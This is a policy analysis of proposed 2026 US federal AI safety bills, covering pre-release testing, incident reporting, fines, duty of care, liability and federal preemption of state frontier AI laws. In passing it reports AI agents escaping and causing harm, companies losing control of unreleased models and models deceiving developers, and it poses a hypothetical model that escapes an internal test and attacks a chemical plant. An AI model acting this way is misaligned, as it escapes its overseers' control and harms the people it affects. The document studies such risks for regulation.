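The bill had been in the Commerce Committee for almost a year when the hacking incidents of summer 2026 gave its sponsors a new argument. In September they wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, saying that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

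### The September bill and Cruz's objection

On 29 September, two weeks after that letter became public, Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which did not yet have a number. Trump was meeting AI executives at the White House the same day, and Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

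The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and let it set technical standards and security controls that AI developers must follow. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

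Those details come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Roll Call did not report how the bill defines a frontier model, what fines it sets or whether the board could stop a release. Enforceable standards could prevent companies from releasing models that fail them, or could lead only to fines after release.

Warner told the Senate that he had cut the bill down as far as possible. He said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Andy Kim of New Jersey, who also spoke for the bill, mentioned the incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed and gave some of the companies credit for their response.

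Cruz objected, and that was enough to stop the bill. He said he shared the concern about AI safety but gave several reasons for blocking it:

- The bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges".
- A federal standard for advanced AI should also deal with the growing variety of state laws.
- Congress should not legislate hastily or without both parties. Cruz was still working on his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar.

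His complaint about authority has some merit. A board that writes binding rules for a fast-moving industry would make decisions that Congress usually debates itself, and under this bill the board would sit inside an administration that opposes mandatory rules. Democrats who worry that political appointees could soften CAISI's findings have reason to worry about the board too. Court review of the board's orders could protect companies from unfair decisions and the public from political ones, though a case could easily take longer than 45 days.

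The objection is harder to reconcile with Cruz's own negotiations. Senators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Cruz could accept such a power, he and Warner disagreed mainly about who would hold it and what would happen to state laws.

The sponsors answered that companies cannot do the job themselves. Schatz asked the Senate whether firms approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" (initial public offerings, or first sales of shares to the public) would restrain themselves or try to raise their share price. He made the same case to Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, saying AI agents were already escaping and doing real harm. This is a good argument for some kind of mandatory rules, but not a response to Cruz's point about how much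 power one board should have.

The attempt had little chance of success because no committee had examined the bill. It did put Cruz's reasons on record and show voters, five weeks before an election, that Democrats had a bill. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Any senator will still be able to object under Democratic control of the Senate. A testing bill that goes through debate will need Republican votes, and Hawley is the Republican most likely to support it. On the day Cruz objected, Hawley argued in The Washington Post for mandatory national security testing of models before deployment.

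The main terms of the three bills are as follows.

| | Warner, July 2026 | Warner and Schatz, September 2026 | Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Dangerous abilities | Frontier models; definition not in Roll Call's account | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Government body | NSA, with a board at NIST | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Department of Energy |
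| What companies provide | Weights and the software to run the model | Access to the model | Materials on request, including weights, code and training data |
| When | 21 days before release | 45 days before release | Before deployment; no set number of days |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent national security threat | No deadline in LegisLetter's summary |
| Minimum daily fine | $100,000 | Not in Roll Call's account | $1 million |
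| Power to stop a release | None based on test results | Not in Roll Call's account | If the developer does not comply |

The government has already shown that it can shut off a model without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used power to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for 18 days.

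Warner complained about the lack of process and transparency in that episode. His argument might also appeal to the companies, which could find a statute with a known tester and deadline easier to accept than a sudden order after customers have started using a model. But a new testing law would not prevent such orders unless Congress also limited the older power to issue them.

### Dangerous abilities or training compute

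Warner's July bill bases the choice of which models to test on what they can do, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill bases it on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them.

Compute is easier to measure. Researchers often estimate it by multiplying the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and then by six. Suppose a company plans a model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens:

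6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The model would cross the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. Trained on half as much text, it would need 6 × 10²⁵ operations and fall below the threshold. The formula is approximate, and some kinds of training need a different calculation, but a company can estimate before training whether its model will cross the threshold. Regulators can check the estimate against records of the chips the company used.

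Compute is only a rough guide to danger. For example, a laboratory could use 10²⁴ operations to train a small model on data about viruses, and that model could be very good at suggesting changes that would make a virus spread more easily. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not cover the model, because its training took only one percent of the threshold. Warner's bill would cover it if the board's tests showed that it posed a serious risk to public health.

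The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations even if it only forecast the weather. Its developer would have to join the program and hand over whatever the Department of Energy requested. Under Warner's bill, the developer would probably have no obligations, because better forecasts do not seriously endanger anyone.

Warner's definition gives the better answer in both cases, but it is harder to apply because someone has to test a model to know whether the law covers it. A developer that never checks its model for skill with viruses may honestly believe it has nothing to hand over, and a less honest developer has a reason not to check. The bill also requires access even if the board has not finished its tests, and it sets no deadline for them, so in the first months companies would have to interpret "high levels of performance" for themselves.

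The phrase "could be modified to exhibit" is also a problem because it could be read to cover almost any capable general-purpose model. It is there for good reason, since a buyer can sometimes retrain a harmless-looking model to do harm. The board would need to decide how much modification counts, because a model that a student could make dangerous in an afternoon poses a greater risk than one that would take experts months.

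The compute threshold would also cover different models over time. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a growing number of dangerous models may fall below 10²⁶. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring more models of ordinary ability above it. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which may pass on some of the large model's skill at much lower cost.

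Congress could combine the two approaches. A developer that crosses a compute threshold could have to run the board's tests, and the results could determine whether it must hand over the model. A separate rule could cover smaller models trained on especially dangerous material, such as data on viruses. This would spare the weather forecaster most of the burden and still cover the virus model. Neither bill does this. A combined rule would be longer and leave more for agencies to decide, which Cruz objected to in September.

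### What the deadlines and fines would mean

If the September bill were in force, a frontier developer planning to release a model on 1 March 2027 would have to give the board access by 15 January, 45 days before release. Under Warner's July bill, it would have to give the NSA access by 8 February, 21 days before release. The White House's current arrangement is voluntary and allows for access up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding, so a company that used the full period would provide the model on 30 January. Warner's bill would therefore make access compulsory but could give the government less time than some companies already offer.

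The extra 24 days in the September bill would help testers, who have to learn how a model works before they can look for rare failures. But developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so a 45-day rule would push them either to finish earlier or to release a model that differs from the one the government tested. The July bill does not specify how large a change would restart the testing period. An effective law would need to do so, because otherwise a company could submit a less capable early version for testing and add abilities afterward.

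Competition makes the delay more damaging. Every American frontier developer would face the same wait, so none would gain on the others, but supporters of light regulation worry about competition from China. How much the delay hurts a company depends partly on planning. A company that builds 45 days into its schedule can use them for its own final tests, while one that has to respond to a rival's surprise release cannot.

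Incident deadlines work differently because nobody can plan for an incident. If the clock starts at discovery, the September bill would give a developer 30 days to report a serious failure, or three days if there is an imminent threat to national security. A month gives the company time to investigate, but it is a long wait for another firm that doesn't know a model has broken into its systems. If the company decides whether a threat is imminent, it can choose the longer deadline when the facts are unclear, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

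The fines differ by a factor of ten. For 30 days of non-compliance, the minimums would be:

- Warner's July bill: 30 × $100,000 = $3 million
- Hawley–Blumenthal bill: 30 × $1 million = $30 million

Over a year, the minimum fines under the two bills would be $36.5 million and $365 million. The seven-day grace period in Warner's bill could eliminate the fine.

The smaller fine looks like a weak deterrent. A company that released its model 21 days early, and then ignored the government for another nine days, would risk a minimum fine of $3 million. If a month's lead over a rival were worth more than that, the company could treat the fine as a business expense. The Hawley–Blumenthal fine is harder to dismiss, and the bill's ban on deployment may matter more than the money, since large customers are unlikely to buy a product that is illegal to sell. The same fine could ruin a small laboratory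 or a university group. A high compute threshold would reduce this problem by limiting the law to the biggest developers.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a powerful model for months without releasing it. Its engineers may have the model write software, run experiments or help build the next model. A model can do damage before its release, as the hacking incidents of summer 2026 showed.

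Suppose the developer in the earlier example finishes training its model on 1 November 2026 and starts using it internally the same day. With a release date of 1 March, the 45-day rule would bring the government in on 15 January, after 75 days of internal use. The 21-day rule would bring it in after 99 days. If the developer never released the model, neither rule would require it to hand anything over.

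Warner's July bill has this gap. It requires a company to provide access before introducing a frontier model "into interstate or foreign commerce," and the section's heading refers to testing before public release. A government lawyer might argue that a company puts a model into commerce when employees in several states use it to produce something for sale. But the fine applies only while the model is available through commerce, which suggests that Warner was thinking of products.

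The September bill handles unreleased models somewhat better. It also counts its 45 days back from release, so an unreleased model could escape testing. But Roll Call described its incident-reporting deadlines, safety plans and security standards as general duties on developers. Depending on the bill's definitions, these could apply to an accident inside a company's lab. The government would then learn about an internal model's failure, but only after it happened.

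Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closest to covering internal use. Its ban on deployment does not apply while a system stays in the developer's custody. But developers who start a training run above the threshold must join the program and provide materials, according to LegisLetter, and the $1 million daily fine applies to this duty too. The Department of Energy could therefore ask for a model's weights while the company was still using it only in-house, if the department knew about the training run. LegisLetter's summary mentions no duty to announce one, so the department might have to rely on its own inquiries or a whistleblower.

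In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Van Hollen's proposal to make developers liable for their internal work addresses the same danger, but liability would apply only after harm has occurred.

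A rule for internal models would be harder to write than one for products, because a release happens on a particular day while internal use grows gradually. Researchers try out many unfinished versions of a model, and a 45-day wait before each trial would nearly halt their work, including their work on safety. More frequent handovers would also create more copies of the weights that foreign spies could steal.

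Congress could reduce these drawbacks by having the duty begin later than the first experiment. It might begin when a model passes one of the board's tests for dangerous abilities, or when the company first lets it act on its own with access to the internet or important internal systems. Government testers could also work on the company's premises so that the weights stay there. Under such a rule, the developer in the example would have had to call in the government in early November, or even before training ended, when changing the model would still have been fairly cheap.

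## A legal duty of care and the power to block a model

Under Warner's July bill, a company could release a model even if government testers found it dangerous. In September 2026 Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a bill that would go further by making companies responsible for preventing catastrophes and letting the government keep an unsafe model off the market. Other senators want to make it easier for injured people to sue AI companies.

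### Duty of care, liability and blocking

Restaurants are already subject to all three kinds of rule. The law requires a safe kitchen, and an inspector can fine the owner for a broken refrigerator before anyone falls ill. A customer who gets food poisoning can sue. If the kitchen is unsafe enough, the health department can close it.

For AI, the three work like this:

- A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A regulator who enforces one can act before or after an accident. The regulator has to show that the company's precautions fell short, but not that anyone got hurt.
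- Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. The injured person acts, by suing, and normally has to wait until the harm has happened. That person usually has to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the injury.
- A power to block lets officials or a judge stop a release, or order a company to withdraw a model. The government has to show that the model is too dangerous to be available, even if the company has been careful.

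The phrase "duty of care" causes most of the confusion because lawyers also use it in ordinary negligence suits, where the injured person must show that the defendant owed them one. Congress could let victims sue over the new duty or leave enforcement to a regulator. Accounts of the Senate draft mention only government enforcement.

### What the draft contained

The three senators have not published their draft. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported the main terms on 11 September, relying on unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks. A second Reuters article, Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added details three days later. Together they describe a bill with these parts:

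- Companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks".
- The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.
- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.
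- States could not enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

All of this was still under negotiation, and Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". That definition would determine how strong the duty was, because a company can sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe and still do too little. The secretary's power to demand proof would help, since the company would have to produce evidence instead of waiting for an official to find a fault.

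The senators also seem to have had different catastrophes in mind. Cruz wrote that the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was outside the negotiations but had commented on the legislation, and she wanted testing for "sophisticated cyberattacks" as well. A bill limited to Cruz's two examples would leave out hacking, the danger that had alarmed Congress that summer.

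### An agency's order or a judge's

It is unclear from the Reuters articles who would have the power to block a model. The Commerce Department was the obvious candidate, because the commerce secretary would enforce the duty of care. But when Cruz stopped Warner's bill, he said he preferred a role for "independent judges".

A judge could become involved either after the department blocks a model or before. If the department could issue the order itself, the company would have to hold its model back while it appealed, and a court would normally consider only whether officials had followed the law and had good reasons. If the department had to ask a judge for an injunction (here, a court order blocking the release), the company could release the model unless the judge had already granted one. Reuters' description of companies challenging a decision fits an agency order better, while Cruz's remark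 is closer to the injunction process. He may only have wanted a strong right of appeal, however.

If the court needed three weeks to decide, an agency order would keep a safe model off the market for that time. If the department had to go to court first, a dangerous model could stay in use while the case was decided, unless the judge stepped in early. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes within hours, but they want evidence of immediate harm. Few judges have any experience with AI, so they would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's.

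The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June is the best argument for involving courts anyway. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that a bipartisan group of House members wrote on 18 June to ask for the reasons, and whether other companies should expect the same. A judge would at least have made officials explain the order. Courts may hear such cases whatever Congress does. Florida, for example, is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

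### From momentum to standstill

The talks had already fallen behind schedule by September. According to Stan, Cruz had called off a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The mood improved on 10 September, and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

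That optimism had faded a day later, on 11 September, when Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell had by then posted her concerns on X. The article still called the bill the most likely vehicle for action in 2026. Four days later Thune said he thought the bill was the "right approach" but would have to see whether it got "any traction", according to Roll Call.

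Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September a law before the election had become very unlikely. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with his own narrower bill, told them that an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the weeks after. Thune was more hopeful. He said the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, according to Kight (2026) in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*.

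On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. He said this frustrated him.

There was no public sign by early December that the talks had resumed. Cruz will lose control of the committee's calendar on 3 January, which gives him a reason to settle before then. Democrats have less reason to hurry because they can soon write their own version, although they will still need Republican votes to pass it.

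### What divided the negotiators

Much of the dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan. Klobuchar said the bill had to require developers "to work with government experts to verify and test models". Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing. Republicans stressed that industry should be involved in any federal standard, Roll Call reported.

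Who tests the models matters because every other part of the bill would use the results. If a company supplied the only tests, the secretary would have to rely on the company's own evidence to judge its precautions and perhaps to ask a court to block its model. Government testers would avoid that problem but would need money and staff that CAISI does not have.

Besides her objections on testing, Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach and did not want Congress to override state laws if the federal standard was weak. In October she published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She is in line to chair the Commerce Committee in January and would run the markup, but a deal that Klobuchar and Cruz could both accept might not satisfy her.

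At least one company also opposed the power to block. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* summarizes a report by Punchbowl, an outlet that covers Congress. According to Punchbowl's sources, the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the law to require companies to tell the public about their systems' risks, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. This account rests on unnamed sources and does not show that Anthropic alone stopped the bill, since the disagreements among senators would have been enough to delay it.

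In June, Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and for legal authority to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. Its plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, but only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The financial thresholds would exempt universities and small firms.

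By October the company had a draft bill with much tighter conditions for blocking a model. Politico obtained the confidential text, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to be imminent, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), and a judge would have to approve the block, according to Vero Patriot's *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold* (2026). A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

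Critics told Tech Times UK that the draft would let technology firms decide how many deaths were acceptable. That is a little unfair, because any power to block a model needs some threshold, and California's 2025 frontier AI law defines a catastrophic risk with the same numbers. But California uses those numbers to decide which dangers a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government may step in. Few officials could prove in advance that a new model would kill more than 50 people.

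### Proposals to let victims sue

People can already sue AI companies under state law, but it has long been unclear whether software is legally a "product". If it is, a victim can argue that its design was defective. If it isn't, the victim may have to rely on claims that are harder to prove. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenager, but another court might rule differently.

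Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley tried to settle the question in September 2025 by introducing the AI LEAD Act. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. Victims could sue a developer for designing a system carelessly, failing to warn of its dangers, breaking an express promise about it, or releasing something unreasonably dangerous. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue too. Durbin is retiring from the Senate in January, so the bill will need a new Democratic sponsor.

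Hawley has also announced a bill on reckless design. In American law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, which is harder to prove than carelessness. If his bill uses that meaning, it would reach fewer companies than the AI LEAD Act, but it could justify heavier penalties. It might also reward ignorance, because a company that never tested its model for hacking skill could say it did not know about the danger, unless the law also punished failing to check for it.

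Van Hollen also wants companies to be liable for harm from their internal work. The AI LEAD Act focuses on products, so it is poorly suited to an experiment that escapes from a laboratory and damages a stranger's computers. The old rule for blasting with explosives might be a better model, because it makes the company pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. Van Hollen has not said whether victims would have to prove carelessness, which would probably matter more to developers than any other detail of his plan.

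Some Republicans besides Hawley accept the principle. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a 291-page draft in March 2026 that would establish federal product liability for AI and require federal safety evaluations of advanced models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Because liability needs no new agency, it appeals to conservatives who distrust regulators.

Liability works badly for the largest dangers. An engineered epidemic could cause more damage than any company could pay for, and fear of lawsuits may not restrain executives who expect their company to go bankrupt or fall behind its rivals. Liability is better suited to smaller, more frequent injuries, which the Senate draft's duty of care would mostly not cover.

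### One hospital, three kinds of rule

Suppose a company finishes a model in January 2027. Its testers find that a persistent user can get the model to break into a records system that many hospitals use. The company adds a filter that stops most attempts and releases the model on 1 March. On 20 March an outsider gets past the filter and shuts down a hospital for six days. The hospital loses $20 million, and a patient dies because an ambulance has to go to another city.

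Under a duty of care, the commerce secretary could have stepped in during February. The company would have had to produce its test results and explain why it thought the filter was good enough, and auditors could have tried to bypass it. One traditional way to judge whether a precaution is reasonable, from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, is to compare its cost with the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size.

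Say that a better filter would have cost $2 million, and that the chance of such an attack during the year was one in four. Counting only the hospital's losses, the expected harm is:

0.25 × $20 million = $5 million

The better filter costs less than the expected harm, so leaving it out was unreasonable. If the chance had been one in twenty, the expected harm would have been $1 million, and the company could have defended its choice. Nobody knows these probabilities well for a new model, so the secretary and the company would argue about them. If the bill covered only biological and nuclear dangers, as Cruz's description suggests, the secretary could not have raised the hospital.

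Liability would begin to matter on 20 March. The hospital and the patient's family could sue, and their best evidence would be the January tests, which show that the company foresaw this kind of attack. The company would blame the attacker. Courts sometimes excuse a defendant when someone else's deliberate crime causes the damage, but are less likely to when the crime was foreseeable. The company would also argue that the attacker could have managed without the model, or that the hospital had neglected its own security. Records of the attacker's conversations with the model could settle whether the attacker needed it.

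The AI LEAD Act would treat the model as a product, so the plaintiffs could point to the better filter as a safer design. They would still have to prove that the design contributed to the attack. A law limited to reckless design would be harder for them to use, because the company did add a filter.

To block the release, the government would have had to act before 1 March. Its testers could repeat the attack on a copy of the records system and show a judge the result. Under Anthropic's draft that might not be enough, because one death and $20 million fall far below the thresholds. But if 60 hospitals ran the same software, attacks on all of them would cost:

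60 × $20 million = $1.2 billion

The government's case would therefore depend on whether the law counted each attack separately or added up everything the model made possible. The government would also have to show that the danger was already imminent while only the company could use the model. After 20 March, imminence would be easy to prove, and an order to switch the model off could protect the other 59 hospitals unless the company had published the weights.

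### The industry's objections

AI companies have good reason to complain that "reasonable" is vague. A developer can't look up how many tests are enough, and might learn it guessed wrong only after an accident, when the danger looks obvious. Doctors and carmakers face the same uncertainty, but they have decades of court decisions and professional standards to guide them.

ARI and its allies offered a partial answer when they asked the Senate to have the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards, so that companies would know the rules in advance and could not write their own. But standards go out of date quickly in this field, and a company that meets an old one may feel safe ignoring a new danger. Congress could treat compliance as good evidence of reasonable care without making it a complete defense. Companies would still face some uncertainty, but less than under a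 duty of care alone.

The complaint about slower releases applies most strongly to a power to block, since even a mistaken order could delay a release by weeks. Any useful power to block will sometimes delay a model that turns out to be safe, so Thune promised too much when he said, as Rozen reported, that Congress could guard against the most serious dangers without hurting the country's lead in AI. Short deadlines for the government to make its case and for the judge to rule would limit the damage. Companies already run this risk with no such deadlines, as Anthropic found in June.

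Either kind of rule could expose trade secrets, but they would be harder to protect in a lawsuit. To prove that it took reasonable steps, a company might have to show officials how its safeguards work, and a leak would help hackers as well as competitors. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information without permission, and auditors could work on the company's premises. In a lawsuit, the hospital's lawyers would demand the January test results and perhaps the engineers' messages about them. A judge could keep these documents out of public view, but the lawyers and their experts would still see them. A company worried about that might tell its engineers to write less down, which would make its models harder for anyone to check.

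## Whether federal rules should replace state AI laws

The Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft would impose new duties on AI companies and, in return, stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Republicans have wanted a clause like this since 2025, and many Democrats distrust it. California already has a frontier AI law in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before Democrats take over the Senate, and Illinois enacted one in July 2026.

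### Floors and ceilings

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state law has to give way if Congress says so or if nobody could obey both. Congress can decide how much room to leave the states:

- A federal floor is a minimum standard that leaves states free to set stricter rules. The federal minimum wage works this way. Most employers must pay at least $7.25 an hour, and many states require more.
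- A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. Packaged food carries the same nutrition label across the country because Congress barred states in 1990 from requiring a different one.

A moratorium is harsher than a ceiling. It stops states from acting without putting a federal rule in place of theirs.

A federal ceiling displaces state law only on the subjects it covers. If the Senate bill covered only biological and nuclear dangers, as Cruz described it, California could probably still require reports of hacking, but not reports that a model had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

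Preemption can also block lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims over its safety. A broadly worded federal AI law could also block claims by the hospital and the patient's family in the earlier example, unless Congress wrote an exception for them.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these large developers must:

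- publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, and no frontier developer may punish its safety staff for disclosing serious dangers to the authorities. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

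California's SB 53 covers internal models, which Warner's July bill largely does not cover. But the state does not test the models or decide how safe they must be. Each company writes its own framework, so it could promise little and still comply.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, but she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal with legislators to amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

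The amended law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter than California's law in other ways, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a higher maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and large developers must pay for the office.

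Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described the result as an emerging patchwork of state rules.

California has kept adding to its own rules. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and starting in 2029 the other will bar unregistered auditors from doing audits that companies need in order to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

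Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher law (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On 18 November his office announced the next steps toward "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). If binding standards follow, California will be setting some of the rules itself, and a federal ceiling would displace much more state regulation than it would today.

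### One incident and three deadlines

Suppose a developer's engineers discover at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, that a frontier model escaped from an internal test over the weekend and broke into a chemical plant's control system. The resulting leak injured two workers. The plant has shut down, so nobody is in further danger.

Both state laws treat a loss of control that causes bodily injury as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report. This example assumes that Warner and Schatz's September bill has also become law, that it covers the incident, and that its reporting deadline runs from discovery.

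| | Normal deadline | Report due in the example | Emergency deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Tuesday, 16 March | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Warner and Schatz's September bill | 30 days | Wednesday, 31 March | 72 hours, for an imminent threat to national security |

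Under a floor, the developer would have to meet all three deadlines. It would probably write one report by Thursday, send it to everyone and add details later, since both states accept amended reports. Under a ceiling with the September bill's deadlines, it would owe only the federal report and could wait until 31 March, 27 days after it would have reported to New York under a floor.

The difference would matter more if gas were still leaking. Both states would require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A responsible company would call at once, but the federal rule would allow it 72 hours if the leak threatened national security, and the full 30 days if it endangered only workers and neighbors.

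Cruz's complaint about state laws suggests that Warner and Schatz did not propose such a ceiling. Congress could instead write a ceiling with New York's deadlines, and the developer would then owe one report by Thursday.

Both states' laws also provide a way to avoid duplicate deadlines. Officials in either state can accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this option would follow the federal deadline, and missing it would also violate state law. The developer would still have to give New York a copy of each report.

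A 30-day rule would hardly qualify, but a 72-hour rule with a 24-hour limit for emergencies probably would. Congress could therefore give companies one set of reporting deadlines without preempting either law.

The state laws also have gaps. The hospital attack in the earlier example would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York, because an outsider misused the model and the damage fell far short of the states' definition of a catastrophe. Companies might not have had to report some of the summer 2026 hacks either, unless the hacks injured someone or the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A federal reporting rule that covered ordinary hacking would give the government information that neither state requires companies to report.

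### The December 2025 executive order

Cruz first tried to stop state AI laws in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium in the Republican budget bill. He and Blackburn negotiated a compromise that added protections for children but still threatened states' federal broadband money. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that the compromise's vague ban on burdening AI could lead to a flood of lawsuits and "a different kind of patchwork", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The Senate removed the moratorium almost unanimously, as Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported. The vote shows that senators would not give up state laws for nothing, but they might still do so in exchange for a strong federal standard.

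Trump kept pressing for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Republicans considered adding a moratorium on state AI laws to that year's defense bill, the NDAA, but Thune called the idea controversial and wanted something that "preserves states' rights", according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*. The bill passed without the moratorium, and Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025.

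A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order directs officials to identify state AI laws they consider too burdensome and to withhold certain federal funds from the states that have them. It also creates an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

The order exempts state laws on some subjects, including child safety, according to Briefly's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard*. It also exempts most state laws on data center infrastructure, and laws on how state governments buy and use AI. But these exemptions appear in the instructions for drafting a bill to send to Congress, so they don't restrict the task force. They also don't cover frontier safety laws such as SB 53.

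The task force won its first case in April 2026. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, described how quickly it happened:

1. On 9 April Musk's xAI sued Colorado in federal court to block the state's AI law.
2. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against the law. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement.
3. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement completely.

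Colorado lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected the governor to sign. But the victory is weak evidence that a court would block SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Colorado's law dealt mainly with AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the state stopped defending its enforcement almost immediately.

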